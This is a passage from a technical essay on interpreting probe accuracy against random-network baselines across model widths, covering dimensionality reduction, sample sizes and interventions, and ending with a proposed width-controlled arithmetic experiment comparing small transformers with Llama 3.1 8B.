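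Components that capture most of the variance can still miss part of a concept. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure of small binary trees in LLMs that were tracing paths through those trees. They kept ten components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. Probe scores improved when they kept more, so some of the signal lay outside the top ten, but the extra directions seemed to matter less to the models' answers.

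For some concepts, reducing the activations to fewer components barely lowers probe accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best layer's accuracy varied by no more than 5 points as the number of components rose from 4 to 64. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical results with 100 components and with all the activations. An untrained copy could still lose more accuracy from the same reduction.

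Reducing the dimension can also distort the gain over random. Kutluozen and colleagues found that the variance linked to position was spread over more than three times as many components in untrained copies of DINOv3 as in the trained model, so keeping 20 components from each would discard much more of this variance from the untrained copies.

The effect of a projection can change during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared full-width probes with probes on a smaller subspace in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, the full-width probes came to outperform the subspace probes during training. The paper notes that the models may have gained information, or the projection's effect on the probes may have changed.

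Comparing the networks at a common dimension is best as a second analysis. The researcher can reduce the activations of the trained networks and their random copies in the same way, then plot the probe scores at several dimensions. These curves show how much of the concept a probe can recover from a given number of directions, while the full-width scores show how much it can recover from the whole layer.

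### How many labelled examples to use

The best number of components also depends on how much labelled data there is. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simplified model where pretraining finds principal components in unlabelled data and the probe is a regression on the top m of them. With plenty of pretraining and few labels, a small m usually works best, but with many labels the probe does better with most of the components. Without regularisation, the error peaks when m equals the number of labelled examples.

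Pythia models showed a similar pattern when probed for sentiment. With 2,000 labelled examples, models further along in training benefited more from a small number of components, m. With larger datasets, accuracy kept rising as m increased. With only about 100 examples, the best m was large again, perhaps because the main directions of variation had little to do with sentiment. Tests on nine language datasets with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M showed no consistent effect of model size.

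At full width, a researcher can either give both probes the same number of examples or scale the number with width. The table uses the earlier formula, d/(N − d − 1), for the error that an unregularised regression adds because it has to estimate its weights. The formula gives this added error as a fraction of the error that would remain with the best weights.

| | Width 128 | Width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
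| 6,000 examples for both | 2% | 582% |
| Ten examples per activation | 11% (1,280 examples) | 11% (51,200 examples) |

Using the same number of examples for both networks puts the wide one at a disadvantage, though a well-tuned penalty reduces it. Scaling the number of examples with width removes this disadvantage, but it gives the wide network's probe 40 times as many examples from which to memorise combinations of inputs, which can raise its random baseline. A small task such as addition modulo 113 may not have enough inputs for this scaling.

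A trained network and its untrained copies have the same width, so either choice is fair within one network, but comparing different networks is harder. It is safest to measure both trained and random scores at several sample sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000, and to add the scaled version where the task has enough inputs. A result that holds at all these sizes is much more convincing than one that depends on a single choice.

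### Do random baselines penalise wide models?

Wide random layers can score close to the maximum, which is one objection to subtracting the random baseline. If an LLM's untrained copies score 0.98, the gain cannot exceed 0.02, however much the model learned. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues reached this point at a width of about 100.

The objection is right that a small gain near the ceiling is not evidence of little learning. But it doesn't justify going back to raw scores, because a raw score of 0.99 would be just as uninformative if random weights gave 0.98. The test is too easy for that network, as it would be for a narrow network with a high baseline, like the one in the invented comparison. Dividing the gain by the remaining error doesn't solve the problem either, because with 1,000 test inputs, a baseline of 0.98 leaves only 20 errors to remove.

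The better response is to make the test harder for random features, in one of three ways:

- **Harder concepts.** For a sum modulo 113, the limit on the expected R² of a simple random layer was 41% at width 5,120. With numbers up to 508 and a modulus of 509, it falls to 5,120/508², or 2%.
- **Fewer examples.** Using only 1% of the part-of-speech labels greatly widened a trained language model's lead over an untrained encoder. This changes the question slightly, from whether a probe can read the concept to how quickly it can learn to.
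- **Held-out combinations or inputs.** The researcher keeps some combinations of inputs, or some inputs altogether, out of the probe's training set.

The last remedy suits number comparison because a probe can compare numbers by learning a separate value for each one. Random embeddings should give the probe almost no information about the size of numbers missing from its training set, while embeddings that encode size would still help.

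For other tasks, the researcher can withhold combinations of familiar inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues left out half the possible combinations of two properties in three image datasets. Yu and colleagues left out whole types of scenario, such as traffic accidents, so the probe could not rely on familiar settings.

The untrained copies should be tested on the harder split too. The drug-discovery study compared its trained and untrained networks on a random split of the molecules. It tested only the trained network on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, so it doesn't treat the results of that test as evidence of learning.

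### What width baselines cannot correct

**Input variety.** A small algorithmic network may have only a few thousand possible inputs, while an LLM takes open-ended text. Probing an untrained copy of each network measures how much accuracy its inputs allow without training, but the gains over these baselines are still hard to compare because they come from different tests. Giving both networks the same arithmetic problems removes most of this difficulty.

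**Pretrained embeddings.** An LLM's token embeddings may already encode a number's size before the first block. The choice between untrained and block-randomised copies as the baseline affects how much of this information the gain includes.

**Different sets of concepts.** An average gain depends on which concepts go into it. Suppose an LLM gains 0.40 on two concepts and nothing on eight others, which a probe can read equally well from any random copy, so its average gain is 0.08. A small network tested on one hard concept might gain 0.40 and appear to have learned five times as much.

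Even a large gain in probe accuracy over a random network does not show that the trained network uses the information, so the researcher also has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, as in the Othello experiments.

Yu and colleagues shifted activations along the directions their probes had found. They tested 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgement at each of five depths. At 60% depth, 33 combinations changed the judgements in the expected direction significantly more often than not. At the final layer, only 9 did, although the probes could still decode the factors well there.

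Dawes and colleagues instead removed the directions found by their distance probe. On school-level mathematics problems, this lowered one chat model's accuracy by 33.77 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 6.23 points. In a reasoning model of similar size, the drops were 5.49 and 2.75 points, respectively.

Interventions need their own controls at each width. Six random directions make up 4.7% of the dimensions in a layer of width 128 but only 0.1% at width 5,120, so removing them as a control will probably do less damage in the wider network.

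### An experiment that isolates width

A direct test would train small networks of different widths on the same arithmetic task and compare them with an LLM. For future work, Kutluozen and colleagues propose a similar test that would measure how quickly the gap between trained and random encoders closes as the number of features grows.

The task could be to add two numbers from 0 to 999 and give the last three digits of the sum. There are a million pairs, enough for ten examples per activation even in a wide layer. The small networks could be transformers with two layers, a fixed head size and widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. They could use an initialisation and training rule that keeps the scale of the activations constant across widths.

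Llama 3.1 8B would be a good LLM for this, because it also has a width of 4,096 and its tokeniser encodes each number up to 999 as a single token. The researcher would have to draw new weights for its untrained copies, and should try more than one standard initialisation rule. The researcher should also check how often the model adds correctly, since a low probe score means something different in a model that cannot do the task.

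Networks can store a sum in different ways, and a single probe target could favour networks that use one of them. The probes could instead predict the sine and cosine of 2πs/T, where s is the sum and T is 2, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000. The researcher would choose T on validation data, using the same procedure for every trained and random network. Each target depends on the two numbers in combination, so its expected R² on a simple random layer of width 4,096 is at most 4,096/999², or 0.4%. Transformers may differ, but their random baselines should be low enough for trained networks to score well above them.

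Probes on a random network should score much higher on an easier target, such as the approximate size of the sum. Including one would show how the effect of width depends on the choice of target.

The difference between the LLM and the narrowest network then splits into two parts:

S(LLM) − S(128) = [S(4,096) − S(128)] + [S(LLM) − S(4,096)]

S(128) and S(4,096) are the scores of small networks with widths of 128 and 4,096. The first bracket measures the effect of width within one task and architecture. The second compares two networks of equal width, so it reflects depth, input format and what the LLM learned from other text. Splitting the untrained copies' scores in the same way shows how much of each difference exists before training.

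If random scores rise with width while trained scores stay level, the gain will shrink, but this won't mean that wider networks learn the task less well. If both stay level and the LLM still scores higher, width probably doesn't explain the difference. If the untrained LLM scores differently from the untrained small networks of width 4,096, the cause is probably depth or input format. Testing untrained 32-layer networks on the small networks' number tokens would help separate those two.

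*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) shows that experiments of this kind are feasible. It trained 400 small networks, controlling their width and other settings, and also tested untrained ones. In one set of 120 trained networks, it compared the network's own output with that of a linear decoder fitted to its activations. The two tied in 103 cases, and the network did better in most of the others. In the group of networks where these leads occurred, they grew with width. On untrained activations, the decoder easily outperformed the network's output, a reversal that a study of trained networks alone would have missed.

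Training the widest networks would take most of the compute. A two-layer transformer of width 4,096 has about 400 million parameters in its blocks, compared with about 400,000 at width 128. A researcher might train ten networks at each width up to 1,024 and three at each larger width. There could be at least 19 untrained copies at every width, since they add no training compute.
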